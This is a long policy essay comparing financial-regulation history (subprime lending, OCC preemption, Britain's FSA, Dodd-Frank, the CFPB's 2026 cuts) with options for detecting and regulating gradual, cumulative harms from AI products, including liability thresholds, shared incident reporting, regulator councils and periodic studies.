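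Subprime mortgages went to people with weak credit histories. A common type in the early 2000s charged a low interest rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards, plus a penalty for repaying early. Many borrowers could not afford the later payments and expected to refinance before the rate rose. That worked while house prices were rising, although the fees on each new loan reduced the borrower's share of the home's value. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) cites research on refinanced subprime loans which found that the risk of foreclosure was 20% higher for loans with a prepayment penalty and about 50% higher for loans with a large final payment.

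At this stage the harm looked like a consumer matter, because a family had signed a bad contract and a broker had perhaps misled them. But the lender often sold the loan within weeks to a bank, which combined it with thousands of others and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. After the sale, the lender lost little if the family stopped paying.

The bank divided each pool of loans into slices, and the lowest slices took the first losses. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 mortgages of $200,000 each. If 10% of the borrowers default and investors lose 40% of each of those loans, the pool loses 4% of its value. If the lower slices absorb losses up to 20% of the pool's value, the top slice loses nothing. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely push the default rate above 13%.

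Nearly all the borrowers relied on rising house prices, so their defaults were not independent. When prices fell, they could no longer refinance. If half of them default and investors lose half of each defaulted loan, the pool loses 25%. The lower slices are then worthless, and the supposedly safe top slice loses about 6% of its value. A bank with $1 of capital for every $40 of assets becomes insolvent if its assets fall by more than 2.5%. By one measure, the large American investment banks had that little capital in 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

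Nobody could easily tell which firms held the losses, so lenders stopped making the overnight loans that many banks depended on. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. By the time the commission reported in January 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes.

The crisis resembled Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, in which small disruptions spread between institutions until a trigger causes the institutions to fail together. It is better evidence for the early steps of her theory than for the last one, since the economy eventually recovered.

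### The Federal Reserve's power over mortgages

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 restricted certain terms in very expensive mortgages and required the Federal Reserve to prohibit unfair or deceptive practices in mortgage lending more generally. The Fed was the only federal body that could set such standards for the whole market, because its rules could bind independent mortgage companies as well as banks.

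Officials were warned early about predatory lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's notes cite a June 2000 report by two government departments and a March 2001 speech by Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor. The Fed tightened its rules that December, but they still applied mainly to first mortgages with interest rates more than eight percentage points above those on comparable government bonds. If the bonds paid 5%, a 9% subprime loan was exempt unless its fees were very high. Ding and colleagues note that almost no mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 met the act's high-cost thresholds. In 2004 the Fed fined Citigroup $70 million for lending violations but, according to the Commission, revised its rules only minimally.

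In July 2008 the Fed finally used its wider power over unfair practices to issue a new rule, which needed no new act of Congress. The rule covered first mortgages with rates at least 1.5 points above the average for borrowers with good credit. If those borrowers paid 6%, it covered loans at 7.5% or more, including the 9% loan. It required lenders to check that borrowers could afford the payments from their income and assets other than the home, and it limited prepayment penalties. The rule took effect in October 2009, when subprime lending had largely stopped.

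The commission's majority called the delay in setting such standards a "pivotal failure". It also rejected the view that regulators in general had lacked the power to protect the system, and gave examples of firms that supervisors could have restrained. It blamed political pressure and a widespread belief that markets would correct themselves.

Four of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed with the majority and wrote two dissents. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas argued that the majority had focused too much on American regulation, since several European countries with different rules had also suffered housing bubbles and bank failures. They listed ten causes, including a worldwide credit bubble. Peter Wallison instead blamed American housing policy, above all the targets that led the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie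 Mac to buy riskier mortgages.

The three-person dissent is a good reason to doubt that stricter mortgage rules alone would have prevented the crisis. But it is still consistent with a link between bad consumer loans and failing banks, since nontraditional mortgages are among its ten causes of the crisis. Wallison's account is harder to reconcile with the majority's, but he also thought too many people had received loans they could not repay.

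### Supervisors with both mandates

The subprime crisis is a poor example of a gap caused by separating consumer protection from bank supervision, because the same agencies were responsible for both. The Fed wrote consumer rules for mortgages and also supervised the companies that owned banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined both their solvency and their treatment of customers. The agencies responsible for savings institutions and many state-chartered banks did the same. Examiners did not need another agency's records to see that a bank was making loans its customers could not repay.

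This history supports separation, and Congress later used it that way. During the boom, expensive loans increased profits, so a supervisor who judged a bank by its current income had a reason to allow them. The theory of agencies with several goals would predict that supervisors put bank stability ahead of consumers, but also that they supervised stability better. Instead, the commission found that they continued to rate banks as safe and sound until shortly before the banks collapsed. A general reluctance to interfere explains failure at both tasks better than a preference for one of them.

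Competition between regulators added to the problem. A bank could choose its supervisor by choosing a national or a state charter. The commission described the result as "a race to the weakest supervisor". One merged agency would have removed that choice, but so would two agencies with clearly separate tasks.

### The OCC displaces state mortgage laws

State legislatures did try to protect borrowers. North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999, and by the end of 2007 about 20 states had laws that were significantly stronger than federal law. These laws restricted practices such as prepayment penalties, high fees and lending without checking the borrower's income.

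In August 2003 the OCC declared that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary. In February 2004 it exempted all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state restrictions on mortgage lending. Another agency had done the same for federal savings institutions in 1996. Independent mortgage companies still had to follow those state restrictions.

The OCC's rule prohibited loans based predominantly on the home's value instead of the borrower's ability to pay, and it banned unfair and deceptive practices. The OCC's *Federal Preemption of State and Local Fair Lending and Mortgage Lending Laws* (2010) defends these standards as comprehensive and argues that a national banking system needs uniform rules. But the standards were less specific than many state laws, so a bank could comply with them and still charge a prepayment penalty that a state had forbidden.

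The OCC also claimed the sole right to inspect national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court let state attorneys general sue national banks to enforce state laws that the OCC had not displaced, such as those against discrimination. But it barred them from conducting their own administrative investigations of the banks. A state could therefore sue once it had enough evidence of a violation, but it had fewer ways to look for a pattern of violations before that.

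Economists have used the 2004 rule as a natural experiment because it freed some lenders from state law and left others bound by it. Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million risky mortgages that lenders had sold to investors. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strong laws, before and after the rule. They measured whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments between December 2006 and December 2008.

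Before the change, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 0.65 times as high in a state with a strong law as in a state without one. Afterwards the ratio was about 0.86, an increase of 32%. Some of that increase came from a general decline in lending standards. The same ratio for independent companies rose by roughly 10%, so the estimated effect of preemption is an increase of about 20% (1.32 divided by 1.10).

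| Type of mortgage | Estimated effect of preemption on the odds of default |
|---|---|
| Refinancing, fixed rate | Up about 20% |
| Refinancing, adjustable rate | Up about 1% for loans made in 2004; no change for 2005 and 2006 |
| Home purchase | Little or no harmful effect |

A 20% increase in odds would raise a 12% default rate among fixed-rate refinancing loans to about 14%. Ding and colleagues think the effect appears mainly in refinancing because state laws were strictest there. That is plausible, but it does not explain why adjustable-rate refinancing loans, which were riskier, changed so little. The sample also omits loans that had ended in repayment or foreclosure before December 2006, and nearly a quarter of its loans came from California.

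Another study suggests that these estimates may be too low. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial deregulation and competition*, found that national banks made more loans with prepayment penalties after the change. Their competitors could not legally copy the penalties everywhere. Where national banks had a large share of the market, competitors instead offered other risky features that state law allowed, such as delayed repayment of principal, and attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. If the OCC's rule also led independent companies to take more risks, they are an imperfect comparison group, and Ding's calculation leaves out part of the harm.

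An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), puts the increase in prepayment penalties at about 14%, apparently in percentage points. About 30% of all loans in the sample had these penalties. National banks' new borrowers had credit scores about 40 points lower. In the more competitive counties, loans from other lenders became 3.5% more likely to default. But the direct effect on national banks explained only about a tenth of the growth in predatory features.

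Preemption made some lending worse, but it was not the main cause of the crisis. Independent lenders, which the OCC had not exempted from state laws, made riskier loans than national banks both before and after 2004. The share of high-cost loans that were exempt from strong state laws rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007, though part of that increase probably came from the failure of many independent lenders in 2007. Lenders could also switch to national charters, as Ding and colleagues report JP Morgan Chase and HSBC did after the OCC's rule.

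### Britain's single regulator

Britain tried a more complete merger. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which received its full powers in December 2001, supervised both banks' solvency and how they and other financial firms sold products. It failed at both, and it did not consistently put prudential work first.

Payment protection insurance, or PPI, was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Banks sold it to many people who could never claim, such as the self-employed, or who did not know they had bought it. The FSA began regulating insurance sales in January 2005. That September the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about PPI to the competition authorities. The FSA reviewed the market, fined individual firms and in 2009 persuaded lenders to stop selling the worst type with personal loans. It did not set detailed rules for handling past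 complaints until 2010, and the banks challenged the rules in court until April 2011.

Firms repaid about £38 billion on up to 64 million policies. That averaged only about £600 per policy, but the total was large enough to matter to the banks' solvency. A single regulator, the FSA, had access to both the complaints and the banks' accounts, yet it took years to act on the scale of the problem. Some of the delay was outside its control, because firms had sold many of the policies before the FSA began regulating their sale.

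The mortgage bank Northern Rock had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing. In September 2007 its customers queued to withdraw their savings, and the government later nationalised it. The Financial Services Authority's (FSA) own reviewers found serious failings in how it had supervised the bank. In its 2011 report on the collapse of another bank, RBS, the FSA acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to capital and liquidity before the crisis, when treating customers fairly had been one of its main priorities.

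A merged regulator can thus favour consumers and still protect them badly. The British experience also weakens the simple explanation of the American one, that bank supervisors neglected customers because they cared more about banks. Both countries had encouraged light supervision, which could have done similar damage under a different arrangement of agencies.

### A bureau, a council and two vetoes

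The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved most federal consumer-finance powers into a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau writes rules for banks and many other lenders, examines the larger banks and takes complaints from the public. In 2013 it wrote a rule requiring nearly all mortgage lenders to make a reasonable judgement that the borrower can repay, extending the main protection in the Fed's 2008 rule.

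Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Fed, the OCC and the bureau. The council looks for dangers that no member would see alone. It can place a large non-bank firm under the Fed's supervision, but it has no general power to give its members orders.

The council can, however, set aside a bureau rule that would endanger the banking or financial system if one of its member agencies asks and two-thirds of its members agree. In 2017 the acting head of the OCC considered asking the council to set aside a rule that let customers join class actions against banks. He did not ask, and Congress repealed the rule instead.

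Britain replaced the FSA in April 2013 with a "twin peaks" system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the solvency of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms treat customers and markets, and also the solvency of many smaller firms. A third body, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, looks for threats to the whole financial system. The law requires the two regulators to coordinate, which includes consulting each other on matters of common interest and keeping a written agreement on how they work together. The prudential regulator can stop the conduct regulator from acting in ways that might threaten financial stability or cause a disorderly bank failure.

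| Arrangement | Main protector of customers | Watches the whole system | If the two goals conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US before 2011 | Bank supervisors, the Federal Trade Commission and the states | No single body | Each supervisor decides for itself |
| US since 2011 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Council can set aside a bureau rule |
| Britain, 2001 to 2013 | FSA | FSA, Bank of England and Treasury together | FSA decides internally |
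| Britain since 2013 | Financial Conduct Authority | Financial Policy Committee | Prudential regulator has a veto |

Both vetoes protect stability from consumer regulation that is too strict. The case for this is reasonable, because customers also suffer when their bank collapses. PPI is an example of the kind of conflict legislators had in mind, since an order to repay everyone at once could have weakened a bank already in trouble. But in subprime lending, it was weak consumer rules that threatened the banks. The council cannot use its veto to make the bureau write a stricter rule or investigate a lender.

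Dodd-Frank also narrowed federal preemption of state consumer-finance law and ended it for national banks' subsidiaries. But the OCC reaffirmed its broad view of its powers after the act passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*. CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, has since asked the OCC to withdraw proposals that would displace state rules on escrow accounts, which hold homeowners' money for taxes and insurance.

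### British pension funds in 2022

The new British system faced an unusual test in September 2022. Many employers' pension schemes had promised fixed payments decades ahead. To match those promises, they had invested in funds that borrowed to buy long-term British government bonds, called gilts. This reduced the risk that an individual scheme would run short of money if interest rates fell.

Suppose a fund has £40 of its investors' money and borrows £60 to hold £100 of long-dated gilts. If interest rates on those gilts rise by one percentage point, their price may fall by about 20%. The fund's gilts would then be worth £80, of which only £20 would belong to its investors. To return to its original ratio of £2.50 in gilts for every £1 of its own, the fund must sell £30 of gilts or collect another £12 from the pension schemes. When many funds sell together, the price falls further and they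 have to sell again.

On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Rates on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point within days. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September to stop the forced sales, and bought £19.3 billion over about two weeks. Pooled funds, which served many smaller schemes, particularly struggled because they could not collect cash from all their investors fast enough.

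Several authorities were responsible for overseeing these investments. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, mainly to protect their members' benefits. The Financial Conduct Authority supervised the British firms that managed the funds, but many of the funds themselves were based in Ireland or Luxembourg and answered to regulators there. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervised the banks that lent to the funds. The Financial Policy Committee had drawn attention to pension funds' borrowing in 2018, but it could not order the Pensions Regulator to limit that borrowing.

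This case comes closer than subprime lending to a gap caused by the split. A pension scheme could manage its own risk sensibly and still add to a danger that the Pensions Regulator had no clear mandate to prevent. Several public agencies that depend on the same AI model could create a similar problem. A body responsible for both pensions and stability could have limited the borrowing, but it might not have done so in time, because officials had also underestimated how fast rates could rise.

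In March 2023 the committee recommended that the funds be able to withstand a rise of about 2.5 percentage points, and that the Pensions Regulator's remit include financial stability, but it did not propose merging the regulators.

### The bureau and the council in 2026

Dodd-Frank funded the bureau through the Fed instead of an annual budget from Congress to protect it from political pressure, but this protection was incomplete. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, and the Trump administration began reducing the bureau's work from within.

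GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Since adopting its new priorities, it had started one enforcement case, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of its staff, or 679 people, left between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau also proposed to cut its workforce by 67% in total, which on GAO's figures would leave about 570 people. It told GAO that its changes would reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits on its authority.

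Courts have delayed the deepest cuts. In June an appeals court declined to let the government proceed immediately with the layoffs and returned the case to a lower court (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). A judge then approved an agreement with the staff union that froze the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became acting director in August (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). In September a Senate committee voted 13–11 to advance the nomination of Brian Johnson, a bank executive and former deputy director of the bureau (Reuters, 2026, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*). In its December report, GAO said a plan to move all staff to headquarters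 was still waiting for a Senate-confirmed director.

*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) reports that in September the council approved a budget of $9.3 million for the next fiscal year and heard that household finances were broadly healthy. The council has a working group on households, which gives it a way to notice consumer problems before they reach banks. 方 (2026), in *美金融穩定監督委員會聚焦AI與地緣政治風險 列2026年監管重點*, a Chinese-language news report on the council's July meeting, adds that it has a working group on AI and expected, before its next annual report, to finish new guidance on placing non-bank firms under the Fed's supervision.

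Having a separate agency made it easier to weaken consumer protection without changing the rest of financial regulation. The administration could replace one director, close that agency's cases and plan layoffs, while the Fed went on supervising banks' solvency. A separate regulator for gradual AI harms would have the same weakness, especially if it imposed immediate costs on companies and nobody could measure the benefits for years.

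Keeping consumer protection inside a larger agency would not necessarily have preserved it. The Fed neglected its power to regulate mortgage lending for more than a decade without a mass layoff or a change in its statute. Cuts to a separate bureau are at least visible, and GAO could count them. A union could also challenge them in court, which would have been harder if the Fed had quietly moved the same number of examiners to other work. Even so, the bureau would not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision.

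A larger problem is that the council depends on its members for information. If the bureau examines fewer lenders, it can tell the council less about abusive loans, and the council cannot send its own examiners instead. The remaining information may also be less secure. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* describes a federal audit that found the bureau slow to fix serious weaknesses and unable to track its data consistently.

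*Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reports that states are expanding enforcement, and Dodd-Frank lets their attorneys general enforce parts of federal consumer law. But the CFPB has withdrawn from joint examinations and enforcement with them. If abusive lending grew again among companies that operate in many states, each state would see its own complaints, and federal officials would have fewer examination reports to help them connect those complaints.

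## Ways to connect separate regimes

When several agencies each see only part of a gradual AI harm, someone has to combine what they see, just as someone has to combine complaints about a national lender when each state sees only its own. Legislators can assign this job without merging the agencies. They can change how the law counts harm, require agencies to share reports and respond to each other, set up a council, name an authority for harms outside every other mandate, or order regular studies.

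### Central control and distributed monitoring

Kasirzadeh outlines such a system, with two tiers that would work side by side and build on existing institutions. For sudden catastrophes, she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For harms that accumulate, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector, share data about emerging patterns and look for signs that the combined damage is nearing a dangerous level.

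She answers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions by arguing that her model's complexity helps regulators decide what to monitor. That argument supports monitoring without showing that it would work. She accepts that researchers still need ways to map how disruptions reinforce each other and to estimate the chance of a wider failure. Her plan also leaves open what each body must share and what the recipient must do with it. The American Financial Stability Oversight Council shows why this matters, since it can warn only about problems its members have looked for.

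### A threshold that counts a year of harm

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths or 500 substantial physical injuries or illnesses, whether from a single event or from all of one developer's models over any 12 months. Property damage above $1 billion in 12 months would also count, as would serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for which the bill sets no numerical threshold. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not list dangerous conduct.

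Because liability under the bill begins at a fixed number of deaths, one more death can greatly increase what a developer owes. Suppose courts award $10 million for each death. A developer whose models caused 99 deaths in a year would owe nothing under the bill, though families could still sue under ordinary law. One more death would make the developer strictly liable for all 100, or $1 billion. The developer would have good reason to contest every case near the threshold, and each family's claim under the bill would depend on proof that the models caused 99 other deaths. A class action could combine the cases, but the bill does not explain how courts should count deaths in separate lawsuits.

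The Future of Life Institute may not have had slow harms mainly in mind. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. And the bill counts only physical injury, so a decade of growing dependence on chatbots would not qualify, however many people it affected.

A broader definition of catastrophe can reduce protection if a law uses it to limit liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If legislators added a twelve-month count to that bill, more victims would lose the right to sue.

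### The 200-million-user assistant after twelve months

Suppose California kept SB 53's thresholds but counted harm from either one incident or a developer's models over any 12 months. The imaginary assistant contributes to 200 serious injuries a year, so it would pass the act's severity threshold of 50. The $2 billion its users lose on worse-value purchases might not count, because a court could decide that someone who overpays by $10 has not lost property. Under the institute's bill, 200 injuries would fall short of 500 and would qualify only if at least 100 of the injured people died.

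The assistant would still not meet SB 53's conduct test, since poor medical advice is not on the list. The twelve-month count would matter more for the unsupervised agent that takes $10 from each of 150 million people over a year. If its false fees count as theft, the single-incident rule is the only requirement it does not meet.

California could delete the list, but the exclusion for public information might still apply. The July text of the federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), contains the same exclusion.

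Deleting the list would also bring in ordinary products. An assistant with 200 million users would pass the threshold of 50 injuries a year at any rate above one injury per four million users, while an assistant with one million users would need a rate 200 times higher. Whether a product qualified would therefore depend more on its popularity than its danger. The threshold would also leave out benefits. If the larger assistant contributed to 200 serious injuries in a year but prevented 600 others by telling people to see a doctor in time, it would still qualify.

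One solution is to count only injuries beyond those that people would suffer with the next-best source of advice, such as a search engine. This resembles the "marginal risk" approach that Newsom's experts recommended, but applied to a year of use instead of a single answer. However, someone would have to know how many injuries would have happened anyway.

### How the baseline rate changes the result

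The example assumes that the assistant adds one serious injury per million users. An investigator would see only the total number of injuries, including those that would have happened without the assistant. The table shows how the evidence changes with the rate of these baseline injuries. All the rates are invented, and chance variation is again the square root of the expected number of injuries.

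| Baseline injuries per million users a year | Expected without the assistant | Chance variation | 200 extra injuries as a multiple of chance variation | Share of all injuries due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 1 | 200 | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 45 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 22 | 4,400 | 66 | 3 | 4% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 141 | 1.4 | 1% |

If the extra injuries must be at least three times the chance variation, the harm shows up in the totals only when the baseline is below about 22 per million. A person who sues in civil court must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Statistics alone can show this only if the assistant accounts for more than half of such injuries, which requires a much lower baseline, below one per million.

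At rates between those two, a statistician could show that the assistant was hurting people but not which people. An individual user would need other evidence, such as a conversation in which the assistant recommended a dangerous dose. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because the user would still have to prove causation, though not fault.

Even the statistician's case depends on an accurate baseline. If the baseline is 10 injuries per million, a 10% error in it amounts to 200 injuries, as many as the assistant causes. People who ask a chatbot about symptoms are also more likely to be ill already, so if they are compared with the general population, the assistant could appear to have caused their illnesses.

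### An outline for amending SB 53

These uncertainties matter less if crossing the threshold leads to an investigation rather than damages. California could keep SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and add a second category, cumulative harm, with lighter duties. The state would penalise a developer for failing to count or investigate injuries, but not for the injuries themselves, which general law would still cover. The deadlines in this outline are illustrative.

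| Device | What sets it off | Who must act | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a year that may be linked to a developer's models | The developer compares the rate with other sources of advice and reports the result | Tracking injuries and estimating a baseline | The developer finds few cases because it looks for few |
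| Shared intake | Any report of harm from an AI product | The Office of Emergency Services records the model and forwards the report within 10 days | Staff to sort reports | Vague reports hide serious ones |
| Referral | An agency finds a pattern it cannot deal with | The receiving agency answers publicly within 90 days | A second inquiry | The answer promises only to "monitor" the problem |
| Council | Agencies disagree about who should act | Their heads choose a lead agency | Senior officials' time | The members cannot agree |
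| Residual authority | Every agency declines a case | A named office investigates and recommends a remedy | New staff | Other agencies send it their difficult work |
| Periodic study | A date set by law | Independent researchers, with data from developers | Large samples | Nobody has to respond to the findings |

### Shared reports and a duty to answer

Pooling reports can reveal a harm that each agency would miss on its own. A 5% rise in an illness stands out only in records where roughly 3,600 or more cases were expected, so ten agencies that each expected 400 could detect it only by pooling their records. This is one of the few situations in which connecting the agencies would itself change the outcome.

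A shared office for reports from the separate regimes would work only if the reports had enough in common. Someone would have to record the model behind each product, because a companion app and a medical assistant may use the same model under different names. The office would also have to remove duplicates, since a family might complain to a regulator, the developer and the police about the same injury. Amendments that widen SB 53's reporting rules would bring in more reports from developers, but most complaints about everyday products would still go to other agencies.

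In Britain, a shared office would have few reports from developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. It also finds no agreed definition of the harms that society should accept, so officials would have no standard for deciding which patterns deserved a response.

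An agency that notices a pattern may need another agency to act on it. EPA's slow referrals under section 9 of the chemicals law suggest that, for AI, the first agency should keep its own powers while it waits, and the second should have a deadline. The second agency should also have to act, decline with reasons, or state that it lacks the power. The last answer would be especially useful because it would give legislators a documented gap to fix. A deadline can't ensure a good investigation, though, and an understaffed agency might decline almost everything.

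### The UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has had a council of regulators since July 2020, when its competition, privacy and communications regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The forum coordinates its members' work on subjects such as algorithms and online advertising, but it is voluntary and cannot give them orders. *Collaborative Oversight* describes similar forums in the Netherlands, Ireland, Australia and Canada.

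In *Coordinating digital regulation in the UK*, the legal scholar Diker Vanberg (2023) calls the forum a step in the right direction but finds serious limits. It cannot settle disputes between members or make them share information. Its members can act only within their own legal remits, so there may still be gaps between them. A new regulator can join only if all four members agree. She recommends legal duties to consult, cooperate and share information, along with an independent chair.

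Her best example of cooperation is the competition authority's investigation of Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites. The change might have protected privacy while strengthening Google's position in advertising. The privacy regulator took part in the investigation, and in February 2022 the competition authority accepted binding commitments from Google. The case shows that two regulators can deal with a shared problem without merging. It is weaker evidence that the forum helped, because the regulators might have cooperated without it.

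The forum's advice service provides better evidence about cost. For a year from April 2024, companies with a new digital product could ask one question and receive a joint answer from all the regulators concerned. DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports the results, drawing on an independent evaluation by the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services. The service received 30 applications, answered nine in full and partly helped another 11. It aimed to reply within eight weeks, but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days. The service cost £1.27 million, including set-up and marketing, or about £63,000 for each company helped.

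Every regulator had to approve each answer, and their different procedures contributed to the delays. Unfinished policy guidance and unclear questions from applicants also slowed the work. The evaluators still found that companies understood the rules better and that the regulators trusted each other more, and they recommended continuing the service on a modestly larger scale.

The pilot suggests that an agency should be able to respond to a danger before all the agencies agree on a joint text. The forum's partial solution was to make one lead regulator responsible for producing each answer. Because the pilot advises companies, it cannot show whether a council would detect gradual harm.

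The forum's own account, DRCF's *Delivering impact through cooperation* (2024), is more favourable and credits its joint publications with helping firms treat consumers better. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concluded that no single body coordinates British AI regulation and that some people harmed by AI will therefore have no redress. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, so a forum of four could hardly coordinate them all.

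Australia made its version, the forum DP-REG, more formal on 17 June 2026, when its four member regulators signed a memorandum of understanding, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding*. DP-REG's own measures of success include signing that memorandum and the satisfaction of people who attend one of its events, but a council could meet both without reducing any harm.

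### An authority for harms nobody else covers

A council can choose a member to handle a problem only if at least one of them has the power to act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the parliamentary hearing that Computer Weekly covered that it cannot regulate the spread of lawful misinformation among adults. Parliament had deliberately left that out of the Online Safety Act. Better coordination would not give Ofcom this power, and an official should not be able to reverse Parliament's choice.

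The House of Lords communications committee proposed something close to a residual authority in 2019. As Diker Vanberg explains, its "Digital Authority" would have looked for gaps, recommended new powers, lent investigators to other regulators and instructed them to deal with particular problems. Its board would have included regulators' chief executives and independent members, with an independent chair. The government rejected the idea because a body that could direct regulators might weaken their independence and take decisions that belong to ministers and Parliament.

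Diker Vanberg calls that a misconception, but the government's objection was reasonable for an authority that can give orders. It is much weaker against one that can only demand information, investigate and publish recommendations. Such an authority could examine whether many small companion apps were making users more dependent on them, then ask the legislature for a rule if nobody had the power to act. A narrow mandate would also be easier to defend in court than a general power over any harm from AI.

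The authority's main weakness would be that it is the last resort. Other agencies could send it expensive or unpopular problems and claim to have dealt with them. Legislators could discourage this by publishing how many cases each agency declined and by requiring the agency with the most relevant expertise to contribute staff.

### Regular studies of slow trends

A periodic study can detect changes that no user would report because, unlike reports and referrals, it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem first. Each year, researchers could repeat a standard persuasion experiment with the latest models, follow a panel of chatbot users, and measure how many planted errors reviewers in public agencies catch.

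Detecting small changes requires large samples. Suppose participants' opinions typically differ from the average by 25 points on a 100-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in persuasion between two years, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each year's group. A three-point difference would require only about 1,100. Officials would have to decide in advance the smallest change worth paying to detect.

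The DRCF has taken a step in this direction by planning research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate the regulators' research (DRCF, 2026). Surveys can show what people fear, but people may not notice that they have become more dependent or easier to persuade. Researchers would also need to keep their questions and tasks the same for years, even as developers replaced the models, to tell real trends from changes in method.

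### Merger and general law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the committee's preference for a single AI regulator that would make policy, monitor results and enforce the rules. At the committee's hearing in February, Baroness Chakrabarti compared this with having one regulator for medicines. The regulators who gave evidence preferred a coordinating body, arguing that AI has so many uses that specialists in each field should oversee it. They had an interest in keeping their powers, but the medicines comparison is imperfect because a medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, whereas one AI model may be used to screen tenants, write software and comfort a lonely teenager. The government had made no commitments by its deadline to respond to the committee, according to Privacy International's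 *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The head of a merged regulator could order its divisions to combine their files. Separate agencies could get much of the same information if the law required them to share it, and each would keep its own budget and expertise. Merging the agencies becomes more attractive if they ignore that requirement or if a harm requires a single decision about both the model and the product.

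*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that a law usually works better when legislators identify the harm precisely and regulate whoever can best prevent it, even though AI harms overlap. For example, software that charges customers different prices can invade privacy, raise costs and discriminate. This argument supports narrow laws with separate duties for developers, sellers and users. It is harder to apply before anyone has established what the harm is, which is when shared reports and regular studies are most useful.

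A simpler alternative is to use general law. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to the catastrophe bill, would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It has no threshold, so a person hurt by bad medical advice could sue without showing that 99 others were also hurt. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could realistically stop the model and whether the developer had tested for severe psychological harm.

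This would be a better remedy for the 200 injured users than a twelve-month threshold. It would do less for people who each lost $10, or in a case with no identifiable victim, such as an agency whose staff had slowly stopped checking a model's advice. California would still need someone to count those harms, even if product liability law compensated the seriously injured.

### Cost, privacy and responsibility

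All these measures need staff, and new duties may achieve little without enough of them. The chair of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission told the February hearing that resources were the greatest obstacle to regulating AI. The commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as equivalent to a 35% cut. Legislators could start with the shared intake and one regular study, then add a residual authority only if agencies kept declining cases. The developer's duties would fall mainly on a few very large companies.

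Companies might have to report the same event under several laws. A single form could satisfy all of them, with each agency receiving the parts it needed. Agencies could still reach different conclusions, and sometimes they should. For example, dangerous advice from a chatbot might be too rare to justify emergency action but still break a consumer-protection law.

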